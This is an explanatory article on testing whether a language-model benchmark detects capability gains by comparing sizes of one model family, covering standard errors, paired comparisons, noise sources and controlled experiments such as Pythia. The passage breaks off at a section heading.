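# Testing Whether a Benchmark Detects Capability Gains by Comparing Sizes of One Model Family

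## Why compare sizes of one model family

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with reference answers and a scoring rule. Researchers run a language model on it and usually report accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Developers publish these figures when they release a model, and companies and governments use them to follow progress in the field.

Two models that both score 87 percent on a benchmark may be equally able. Or one may be a good deal better, but the benchmark doesn't detect the difference because its questions are too easy for both models, or too few. In its overview of technical performance, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the gap between top models is shrinking, and also that benchmarks face growing questions about their reliability. The more serious the doubts about reliability, the less confident we can be that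 the gap is shrinking.

The problem is common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best model on each of 60 text benchmarks with the chance error in that gap. On 29 of them, the top models scored close enough together to put the benchmark in one of the two most compressed of five categories. That count depends partly on the method. To stop very large tests from dominating, the paper treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which inflates the chance error. When it used the full n, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18 percent of them stayed in the same category.

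Akhtar and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of plateau is more convincing than their count. On a *saturated* benchmark, the top models are statistically alike and close to the highest score that seems attainable. On a *stagnated* benchmark, they are alike but not close to that score, and the cause may be the models, noise, flawed questions or a benchmark that is not sensitive enough. Akhtar and colleagues concede that the two are often hard to tell apart from leaderboard data.

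Testing whether a benchmark detects capability gains requires models whose order of capability is already known. Comparing several sizes of one model family provides that order without relying on other benchmarks. Other benchmarks could also supply an order, and they do tend to agree. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them. But this would mean checking one benchmark against others, and Epoch AI notes that their agreement depends partly on which models are in the sample, since models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

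### Sizes, families and stages of training

A model's size is its parameter count, the number of internal values that training adjusts. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion. A *dense* model uses every parameter to process each token (a word or piece of a word). A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it has two sizes, total and active. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones, so it is larger than the dense Qwen3-32B by total parameters but smaller by active parameters.

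Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a *base model*. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions, hold a conversation or reason at length before answering.

A *model family* here is a set of models released under one name by one developer, with similar architecture and training but different sizes. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a family similarly, by shared pretraining procedures, data sources and architecture, and adds that it is a working grouping, not a sample from a larger population of families. A *size series* is the set of members chosen for a comparison, ordered by parameter count. The *scaling curve* plots benchmark score against size, and a *step* is the change between two neighbouring sizes. *Resolving* two models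 means showing a difference between them larger than chance would explain.

A benchmark has difficulty distinguishing models near the *ceiling*, where almost all of them succeed, and near the *floor*, where almost all fail. (On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score from guessing.) If a share p of the models answers a question correctly, the variance of their scores on that question is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when half succeed and drops to zero when all succeed or all fail. Questions that don't separate models can make up a large part of a test. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) found that 148 of the 406 questions in a benchmark of Indian financial regulation did not separate any two of twelve models.

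### What differs between unrelated models

Ordering models from different developers by size or training compute only roughly ranks them by capability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores. The developer explained another 14 percent across the whole sample and up to 34 percent in narrower samples, and a large remainder was specific to individual models.

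Some of what remains has little to do with ability. Pall scored the same answers from the same twelve models twice, once by strict string matching and once with a judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers. Under strict matching, a model that wrote "19,000 crore" where the reference had "Rs. 19,000 crore" could fail even if its arithmetic was correct. The two rankings showed no positive relation (a rank correlation of −0.27, not significantly different from zero). The model that came last under strict matching tied for first when Pall accepted answers that passed either rule. The models also had different limits on answer length, so the scoring rule may not be the only cause of these differences.

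The best evidence on unrelated models concerns how well each one had been prepared for the kind of test it was given. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this preparation "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from contamination, where the training data contains test questions or close copies. If a developer adds multiple-choice exercises to the pretraining data, the model will do better on multiple-choice exams in general, even if none of their questions were in the data.

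They evaluated 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions testing knowledge) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems that take several steps). They split the models at November 2023, roughly when technical reports began to mention such preparation, and fitted

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · new

Here r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute (about 6 × parameters × training tokens), c is the point at which scores start to rise, and "new" is 1 for the later models and 0 for the earlier ones. θ is how much higher the newer models score at equal compute, which was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

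Next they gave every model the same extra training before each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer significant.

Differences due to compute remained after the extra training, and compute predicted scores more closely after the adjustment than before. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also gave copies of older models the task training, which produced artificial leads of 9 and 22 points, similar to the leads they had set out to explain. Training both groups further on the same data removed those leads too.

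Leaked questions are a poor alternative explanation, at least for the multiple-choice result. Evaluators usually score ARC and HellaSwag by which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. Newer models had no advantage under this scoring, but they led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does.

Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 looked better than both Llama 2 (from Meta) and Pythia (a family of open research models), and every Pythia model scored about as well as guessing. After the adjustment, the three families' scores followed much the same curve against compute. Individual models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21.

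*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the adjustment to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Agreement between the benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so a good part of the disagreement had come from unequal preparation. But the adjustment requires suitable training data for each test and access to the models' weights, or at least to a fine-tuning service, which some commercial developers do not readily offer.

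Developers also choose to make their models good at different things. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for these differences in the scores behind Epoch's capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave every listed benchmark a positive weight, which is consistent with a single general capability.

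Models scored higher on the second component for doing well on tasks that involve operating a computer or acting over many steps, and lower for doing well on vision and very hard mathematics. The top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant against random data, and the analysis had to estimate many missing scores, so it would be weak evidence on its own. However, Epoch AI's later *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) supports it. The paper compares Claude models' results in each field with their scores on a general index and finds the pattern its title describes, though the mathematics gap may have narrowed in recent versions.

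If a Claude model and an OpenAI model tie on a mathematics benchmark, we can't infer that the benchmark is insensitive. The Claude model could well be more capable in general, while the two are equally good at mathematics.

### What a size series holds fixed

A size series removes much of this, if not all. Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues (2026) cite similar architecture as their reason for using the Qwen3 family in *FINESSE-Bench*. Four Qwen3 models scored almost alike on public finance benchmarks and far apart on specialised ones. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how much judge models' verdicts shift when the prompt is reworded, includes a Qwen3 size series because a reviewer asked for one. It notes that comparing across vendors "confounds scale with training recipe".

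The reasoning runs as follows.

1. Unrelated models differ in training data, tuning, answer format and preparation for the test, so neither a gap nor a tie between their scores has a single explanation.
2. Members of a size series share most of these things, and the main difference left is the parameter count.
3. The larger members are better at the task.
4. A benchmark that is sensitive to ability at the task should therefore give a rising scaling curve, with steps larger than chance would explain.
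5. If the curve does not rise, either the benchmark is failing to resolve real differences or the third statement is false for these models.

The second statement depends on the choice of models. Mertens and colleagues found that even among models from the same developer, and after allowing for release date, those at the 90th percentile turned compute into score 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Their sample mixes generations and specialised versions, so the spread within one release is probably much smaller, but a shared brand name does not guarantee similar efficiency. Zhang and colleagues found that benchmarks ranked models inconsistently within a single family, though they used "family" loosely. Their Qwen group covers three generations and includes both base and instruction-tuned models.

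Mixing models from different stages of training would be enough to make a size comparison misleading. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that various groups had tuned for reasoning. In published results, the tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher in mathematics. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained all the models on the test's format, first using one solved example and then using only the majority vote among each model's own answers. The average lead nearly vanished. All of these models have the same number of parameters. If a series paired a small tuned model with a larger base model, scores might well fall as size increased, but neither size nor the benchmark would be the cause.

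Everything else depends on the third statement, that the larger model is better at the task. This is well supported as a general tendency. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, ten times the training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, holding developer and period constant. Compute is proportional to parameters when the amount of training text stays the same, so by that estimate, if a model answers 50 percent of questions correctly, one four times as large would answer about 62 percent correctly. But the estimate is an average over hundreds of models on one broad test, and it does not show that a particular 32-billion-parameter model reads balance sheets better than the 14-billion-parameter model in the same family. Developers can change this ranking by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs, and on some tasks scores fall as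 models grow.

In the *JudgeSense* series, verdict stability did not rise steadily from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. The measurement may have been too coarse to show an improvement, but it seems at least as likely that a larger model is not a steadier judge. Comparing three sizes of one family is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Comparing sizes in more than one family can help show whether a flat result comes from the models or the benchmark. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models simulate human behaviour, reports significance tests between sizes in three families. Google's Gemma 3 gained 20.5 points between 4 and 12 billion parameters, but a negligible 0.3 between 12 and 27 billion. It is more likely that the two larger Gemma models are about equally good at this task than that the benchmark had reached its ceiling, because it still detected gains in the other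 families. Llama 3.1 gained 11.8 points between 70 and 405 billion parameters, and every step in the Qwen2.5 series was significant.

A flat curve can also come from a poor match between a benchmark and a family. Before the adjustment, Pythia models of every size scored near chance on MMLU. Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 scores rose with size on the same questions, and so did Pythia's once the models had been trained on the task, so size did help Pythia and MMLU could detect gains. Whether a benchmark can detect differences in capability therefore depends on which models are tested.

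### Resolving, ordering and measuring

When comparing sizes of one model family, it is useful to distinguish whether a benchmark detects differences between models, ranks them correctly, and measures the intended ability. A benchmark can separate models but rank them in the wrong order, or rank them correctly while measuring a different ability. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for safety, security and privacy, similarly separates discrimination, stability and validity, and argues that none of them can substitute for another.

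A benchmark must first resolve differences between models, because the rest depends on it. A benchmark that gives every model nearly the same score "orders them by noise", as *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) puts it. That audit measures discrimination by how widely scores spread across models, using the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. Spread is easy to compute for any collection of models, but it doesn't show whether they are in the right order. A benchmark that reversed the true order would get the same Gini coefficient as one that had it right. Pall's two scoring rules spread the twelve models over about 15 and 8 points, respectively, but they cannot both have ordered the models by quality of reasoning.

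The sizes of one model family provide a capability ranking to check the benchmark against, on the premise that larger models are more capable. If that premise holds, scores that rise with size by more than chance are evidence that the benchmark can distinguish these models and rank them correctly. A significant fall would suggest that it ranks them incorrectly, and a flat curve would suggest that it can't distinguish them.

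The comparison tells us much less about the third property, because so many abilities improve together as models grow. For example, when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stopped listing the answer options on MMLU and instead scored the likelihood of each answer as a continuation, the newer models' lead fell from 7 points to less than one. They concluded that the usual form of the test measures a mix of knowledge and skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Improvement in either could make MMLU scores rise with each increase in model size. The researchers could separate the two only because they changed the form of the questions and kept the models the same.

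## How small a difference a benchmark can resolve

A score difference between two model sizes means little until we know how large a difference chance alone could produce. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. A model's true accuracy, p, is the share of that pool it would answer correctly. Its benchmark score estimates p, and the *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in that estimate.

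### The error in a score and in a gap

Give each answer 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average is p. Squaring a 1 or a 0 changes nothing, so the average of the squared scores is also p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging over N independent questions divides the variance by N, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points on 300 questions and 0.63 points on 4,000. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score should contain the true accuracy about 95 percent of the time.

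On small benchmarks these ranges are too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula fails when a model answers every question correctly. A score of 30 out of 30 gets a standard error of zero, as if the model's ability were known exactly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions. For 30 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 89 to 100 percent.

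When two models' chance errors are independent, the variances add:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Suppose a smaller model scores 80 percent and a larger one 83 percent. On 300 questions, the standard error of the gap is 3.2 points, which is larger than the gap itself. On 4,000 questions, the standard error is 0.87 points. The gap is then 3.5 times the standard error, and a gap that large would very rarely arise by chance.

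This *unpaired* calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. If the draw happens to include many hard questions, both scores fall and the gap between them changes much less. A *paired comparison* makes use of this by looking at the difference on each question. Let b be the share of questions that only the larger model answers correctly, and c the share that only the smaller one does (these are inversions, which have a section of their own later). The difference on a question is then 1, −1 or 0. Its average is b − c, the average of its square is b + c, and so

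SE(A − B, paired) = √((b + c − (b − c)²)/N)

A 3-point gap could come from b = 10 percent and c = 7 percent. The table shows what follows.

| | 300 questions | 4,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the 80 percent score | 2.3 points | 0.63 points |
| Standard error of the gap, unpaired | 3.2 points | 0.87 points |
| Standard error of the gap, paired | 2.4 points | 0.65 points |
| The 3-point gap in paired standard errors | 1.3 | 4.6 |
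| True gap with an 80 percent chance of detection | 6.7 points | 1.8 points |

The same two scores could also come from b = 4 percent and c = 1 percent. The paired standard error on 300 questions would then be only 1.3 points, and the gap between the scores would be 2.3 times that, enough to count as resolved. So we can't tell whether a benchmark has resolved two models from their accuracies and the number of questions alone. We also need to know how often exactly one of the models was right, which published score tables rarely include.

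The last row of the table uses a higher threshold than 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, luck would push the observed gap below that mark half the time. To pass it 80 percent of the time, the true gap has to be 2.80 standard errors. Turning this round gives the number of questions required to detect a true gap δ, where σ² is the variance of the difference on one question:

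N = (2.80)² σ²/δ²

For the first version of the invented example, that is about 1,475 questions. With 300 questions, the chance of detecting a true 3-point improvement is about one in four. A flat curve on a small test is therefore poor evidence that the models are equal. Two models that both score 80 percent on 300 questions could easily differ by 4 points in true accuracy.

### Data noise and prediction noise

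Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from having drawn one set of questions and not another. The two variances add up to the total:

total variance = variance between questions of the model's expected score + average variance of its score on a fixed question

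The first term on the right is data noise and the second is prediction noise. Running the model several times on each question and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

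Setting the model's temperature (the degree of randomness in its choice of words) close to zero may only replace prediction noise with data noise. If a model has a 60 percent chance of answering a question correctly, removing the randomness can turn that into a certain success, and a 40 percent chance into a certain failure, so results differ more from question to question. Wang observed something like this on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

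Wang then computed the paired noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. For models of similar ability giving one answer per question, a simple rule fitted most of them:

Var[A − B] ≈ Var[A] = p(1 − p)

The standard error of the gap between two models is about the same as that of one model's score. Wang explains this rule by assuming that both models have the same chance u of answering a given question correctly, and that u varies between questions according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts most values of u near 0 or 1. Given u, the two answers are independent, so their difference has variance 2u(1 − u). The average of u is p and the average of u² is p(p + 1)/2, so the average variance is 2p − p(p + 1) = p(1 − p).

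The rule is convenient for reading other people's scaling curves because it needs only a score and a question count. It gives 2.3 points for the invented example on 300 questions, compared with 2.4 from the full calculation. One exception is multiple-choice tests where models score close to guessing, on which Wang found noise nearer to the unpaired level. Wang also did not account for questions that come in related groups.

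HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows how much the method matters. These are Wang's figures for typical pairs of models with accuracy around 50 percent:

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
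| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work well together because the same questions are hard for similar models. Pairing therefore cancels most of the data noise, and the remaining noise is largely prediction noise, which averaging can remove.

With enough runs, almost any difference between models becomes statistically significant, even one that may be too small to matter. Wang imagines two models with a 60 and a 61 percent chance of success on every one of 100 true-or-false questions. Averaging over enough runs would distinguish them, but if each model gave the majority verdict of many attempts, both would score 100 percent.

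Repeated runs on their own can't supply an error bar for a claim about ability, because the questions never change. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which studies AI agents that carry out tasks over many steps, puts the median variation between runs at 1.5 points. By the standard formula, detecting a 1-point improvement would take about 35 runs of each agent, and a 2-point improvement about 9. Even then, we would have learned only that one agent is better on those particular tasks. (Researchers who train their own models also have to deal with checkpoint noise, the variation in scores between neighbouring stages of one training run, which they compare with the gaps between models as a signal-to-noise ratio.)

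### How many questions real comparisons need

In a worked example, Miller calculates that a benchmark needs 969 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point gap, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Miller mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between two scores. If each score has variance 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5, the difference has variance 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 727. Miller also assumes no prediction noise, which is a bigger problem. With one answer per question and accuracy near 50 percent, Wang's rule gives about 2,200 questions. I would trust that figure more for ordinary benchmark runs because it is based on measured noise.

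In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) applied the paired formula to public leaderboards. Comparing every pair of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks gave 40 score gaps. Kotawala counted a gap as unresolved if a true gap of that size would have less than an 80 percent chance of being detected, which is a stricter test than asking whether the gap exceeds chance. Eleven of the 40 gaps were unresolved. These included all seven gaps of 2 points or less, and none was above 5 points. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved.

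Pairing reduced the number of questions required by a median factor of 2.15, close to the factor of about 2 that Wang's rule implies. The factor depends on how closely the two models' right and wrong answers match. In the MMLU-Pro top ten, one pair with a gap of 1.2 points and a correlation of 0.92 between their answers needed about 1,700 questions. Another pair had a larger gap, 1.9 points, but a correlation of 0.45, and needed about 5,800.

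Models from one family may well agree more than unrelated models on which questions they get right and wrong, in which case a benchmark would need fewer questions to resolve differences between sizes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support. It found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or an architecture, or are similar in size. But pairing depends on whether models get the same questions wrong, not on whether they then choose the same wrong answer. Models far apart in size will also agree less than neighbours in the series.

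### Questions that share a source

All these formulas assume independent questions. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or generate many variants of one problem. A model that misreads the passage may fail every question about it, so the test provides less information than the same number of independent questions would. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error.

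Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how reusing templates affects the spread of scores on GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where V is the number of questions per source (here, a template) and ρ is the correlation between questions from the same source. With V = 10 and ρ about 0.74, the factor is 7.7, so the 100 problems gave about as much precision as 13 independent ones. The effect was smaller for programming tasks, where drawing 40 tasks from two software projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

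Financial questions often share documents. The 406 questions in Pall's benchmark come from 34 regulatory documents, one of which supplied 63 of them.

Pairing removes the part of this effect that affects both models equally, but not the part that favours one of them. In Kotawala's MMLU-Pro data, the fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, and 432 questions seemed enough to detect the gap. But the gap was concentrated in certain subjects, so treating the 14 subjects as a sample of possible subjects raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark has. The smaller figure is reasonable for a claim about those 14 subjects alone, but the larger one matters for generalising to other subjects.

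### Which questions separate models

Ignoring a small term, the size of a paired gap in standard errors is

(W_L − W_S)/√(W_L + W_S)

where W_L is the number of questions only the larger model gets right and W_S the number only the smaller one does. In the first invented example, these are 30 and 21, which gives 9/√51, or 1.3. Questions that both models solve, or both miss, appear nowhere in the formula. Adding 1,000 questions that both can answer would make the benchmark look much more substantial without making it any better at telling these two apart.

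The same idea extends to a whole series of models. If k of m models answer a question correctly, each of the k differs from each of the other m − k, so the question separates k(m − k) pairs. Four models form six pairs. A question separates four of those pairs if two models solve it, three if one or three models solve it, and none if all or none of the models solve it.

Pall used this count on twelve models, where a question can separate at most 36 of the 66 pairs. The 134 questions that between four and nine models answered correctly made up a third of the benchmark and produced 69 percent of the separations. However, a size comparison needs most separations to be in the same direction, and the count includes separations in either direction. If only the smallest of four models solves a question, that question separates three pairs, all in the reverse of the expected order.

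As scores approach 100 percent, the standard error shrinks, but the gaps between models' scores shrink faster. By Mertens and colleagues' estimate, the same fourfold increase in model size would raise a score from 50 to 62 percent on a medium-difficulty test but only from 95 to 96.8 percent on an easy one. By Wang's rule, a benchmark needs about 140 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the first improvement, and about 1,100 to have the same chance of detecting the second.

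*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) places every question on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 1 and finds the widest interval that contains no questions. The paper proves that if a model improves only within an interval no wider than that gap, the benchmark may miss the improvement however many times it is run. If the improvement covers a wider interval, enough runs will detect it.

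Of the 25 benchmarks analysed, eight had a gap covering at least a tenth of the scale. Most of the eight are small tests, but the number of questions is not the only factor that affects the gap. HumanEval's gap was 0.165, while MATH-500, with 500 problems, had a gap of only 0.058.

The worst case, in which a model improves only at difficulties where the benchmark has no questions, seems unlikely for a step in model size. Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty with a formula in which the chance of success depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Under that formula, a more able model improves at every level of difficulty, and most where it previously had about an even chance. But a real improvement will still barely move the score if the benchmark has few questions on which the models have a middling chance of success. This is relevant to the difficulty profile of the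 finance benchmarks, discussed later.

### The minimum detectable accuracy difference

Another way to find a benchmark's resolution is to shrink it and see when its ranking of models changes. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) did this with subsets of four benchmarks in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* Their *minimum detectable accuracy difference* is the smallest gap between two models on the full benchmark at which a subset ranks them in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80 percent of the time.

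The MMLU-Pro analysis used the results of 470 models. With 10 questions, even the best method of choosing them could not reliably order models less than 3.5 points apart. For models 2 points apart, no method got the order right more than 65 percent of the time. With 250 questions, the minimum detectable difference was 2 points or less, and choosing questions at random worked about as well as the more elaborate methods.

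Models of the same size were harder to rank because their scores were close together. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, subsets of 25 questions had a minimum detectable difference of at least 5 points, and 51 percent of the pairs differed by 5 points or less. With 1,000 questions, the minimum detectable difference fell to 2 points for most methods, but 21 percent of the pairs were still too close to distinguish.

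The figure of two points from 250 questions looks far better than the earlier results because it uses a much lower standard. Ranking two models correctly 80 percent of the time requires a true gap of only 0.84 standard errors, whereas an 80 percent chance of a significant result requires 2.80. The number of questions needed grows with the square of that ratio, so testing for significance takes about eleven times as many questions for the same gap. A subset that usually ranks two models correctly may therefore be far too small to show that they differ.

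### Rising curves and luck

Scores can rise with every increase in model size by chance, even when the models are equally good. If m models are equally good and no scores tie, all m! possible orders (m × (m − 1) × … × 1) are equally likely. The chance that scores rise with every increase in size is therefore 1 in 2 for two models, 1 in 6 for three and 1 in 24 for four.

A 1 in 6 chance is well above the usual 5 percent threshold, and the chance of a misleading result rises when researchers run the same three models on many benchmarks. If ten benchmarks could not distinguish the models at all, and their errors were independent, there would be an 84 percent chance that at least one showed scores rising with each increase in model size.

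A perfect order is still modest evidence of improvement. If three models truly improve by 3 points at each step on a 300-question test, and each gap has a standard error of 2.4 points, they will appear in the right order about 79 percent of the time. Three equal models would appear in that order about 17 percent of the time. Seeing the right order therefore multiplies the odds of a real improvement of this size, relative to no improvement, by a little under five. The evidence would be weaker for smaller steps.

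The size of each step, measured in standard errors, shows whether a benchmark can separate the models. If three models score 80, 81.5 and 83 percent on 300 questions, each step is about 0.6 standard errors and the full rise is only 1.3. With the same scores on 4,000 questions, each step is about 2.3 standard errors and the full rise is 4.6. The two curves look identical on a graph, but only the larger benchmark separates each model from the next. Testing several steps also calls for a stricter threshold, because each test is another chance of a false positive. The simplest correction raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.24 for two steps and 2.39 for three.

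Neighbouring steps also share a model, so if that model scores high by chance, the first step looks too large and the second too small. A steady improvement can then look like a jump followed by a plateau. Before explaining a bend in a scaling curve, it is worth checking whether chance alone could have moved the shared model's score by that much.

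## Experiments with models trained for the comparison

Companies that release a model family seldom publish everything that changed from one size to the next. Researchers who train the models themselves can control what changes. They can train models of different sizes on the same text, or keep the size fixed and vary only the training data or only the *random seed*, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

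### From GPT-3 to Pythia

OpenAI trained GPT-3 at eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists their configurations. In a chart that the AI Index (2021) adapted from that paper, average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rises with size, and it rises faster when the prompt contains several solved examples than when it contains none. This was good evidence that larger models were generally more capable, but it was less useful for judging any one benchmark, because the average could rise even if accuracy on some of the 42 stayed flat.

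In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released a public series of eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same tokens, about 300 billion, in the same order and with the same batch size, and saved 154 *checkpoints* of each (copies at successive points in training). They put consistency ahead of performance, for instance by using the same layer design for every model, although common advice was against it for the smaller ones.

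Size is still not quite the only difference. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, is about eight times higher in the smallest model than in the largest. Depth also doesn't always increase with size. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers, while the 1-billion-parameter model has 16. Relative size also depends on which parameters are counted. Pythia-160M is 2.3 times as large as Pythia-70M going by their names, but 4.5 times as large without the embedding parameters, which convert tokens to vectors and back. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out the embedding parameters for most analyses.

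Giving every model the same text also means that the 70-million-parameter model gets over 4,000 tokens per parameter and the 12-billion-parameter model about 25. Other researchers keep that ratio constant by training larger models on more text. A tenfold increase in parameters then takes a hundred times the compute, compared with ten times in Pythia. Both designs are reasonable, but their scaling curves will probably differ in steepness for reasons unrelated to the benchmark.

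Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained five small Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, nine more times each with different random seeds. On four of eight benchmarks, larger models consistently scored higher, with little variation between seeds. On the other four, which included ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions), every size scored about as well as guessing. The results on the first four benchmarks show that the models differed in capability, so the flat scores on the other four are a floor effect. It is hard to establish this as clearly with commercial models.

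Van der Wal and colleagues also measured agreement between the repeated runs on individual answers, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Runs of the same size with different seeds reached only about 0.5. Two models can therefore get different questions right even when their size, data and method are the same.

### From answer probabilities to accuracy

Researchers had long been able to predict from scale how well a model would predict text. Scores on particular benchmarks were harder to forecast, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the reason in how evaluators calculate multiple-choice accuracy. They used Pythia and four other families on twelve benchmarks. The usual calculation goes like this:

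1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of all the text it could produce.
2. Undo the logarithm to get the probability itself.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct answer's share.
4. Award 1 point if the correct answer has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

The wrong options enter at stage 3. With invented figures for a four-option question, a larger model can do better at the first two stages and worse at the last two:

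| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the most likely wrong option | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Correct answer's share | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| Points | 1 | 0 |

The larger model assigns twice as much probability to the correct answer as the smaller one, but it also assigns more to one wrong option. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by orders of magnitude.

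To measure the effect of each stage, they calculated the correlation between score and compute separately for each question, across the models and checkpoints of a family. On ARC-Challenge, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at stage 1. Stage 2 can't change a rank correlation, because it leaves the scores in the same order. The proportion fell to about 40 percent at stage 3 and fell again at stage 4. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability on the right answer, did not restore the correlation, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

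Some of the last fall occurs because a score that can only be 0 or 1 cannot correlate perfectly with compute. If a share q of the models answers a question correctly, and those are the models with the most compute, the rank correlation is √(3q(1 − q)). This is above 0.75 only when q is between a quarter and three quarters. A question that only the tenth of models with the most compute can answer would get a correlation of 0.52, even though it separates them perfectly from the rest. This effect cannot explain the larger fall at stage 3, where the scores before and after are both continuous, so the argument about wrong options still holds.

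In a size series, accuracy can therefore stay flat while the underlying probabilities improve, so the questions may be able to separate the models even when the scoring rule doesn't.

### Predicting large models from small ones

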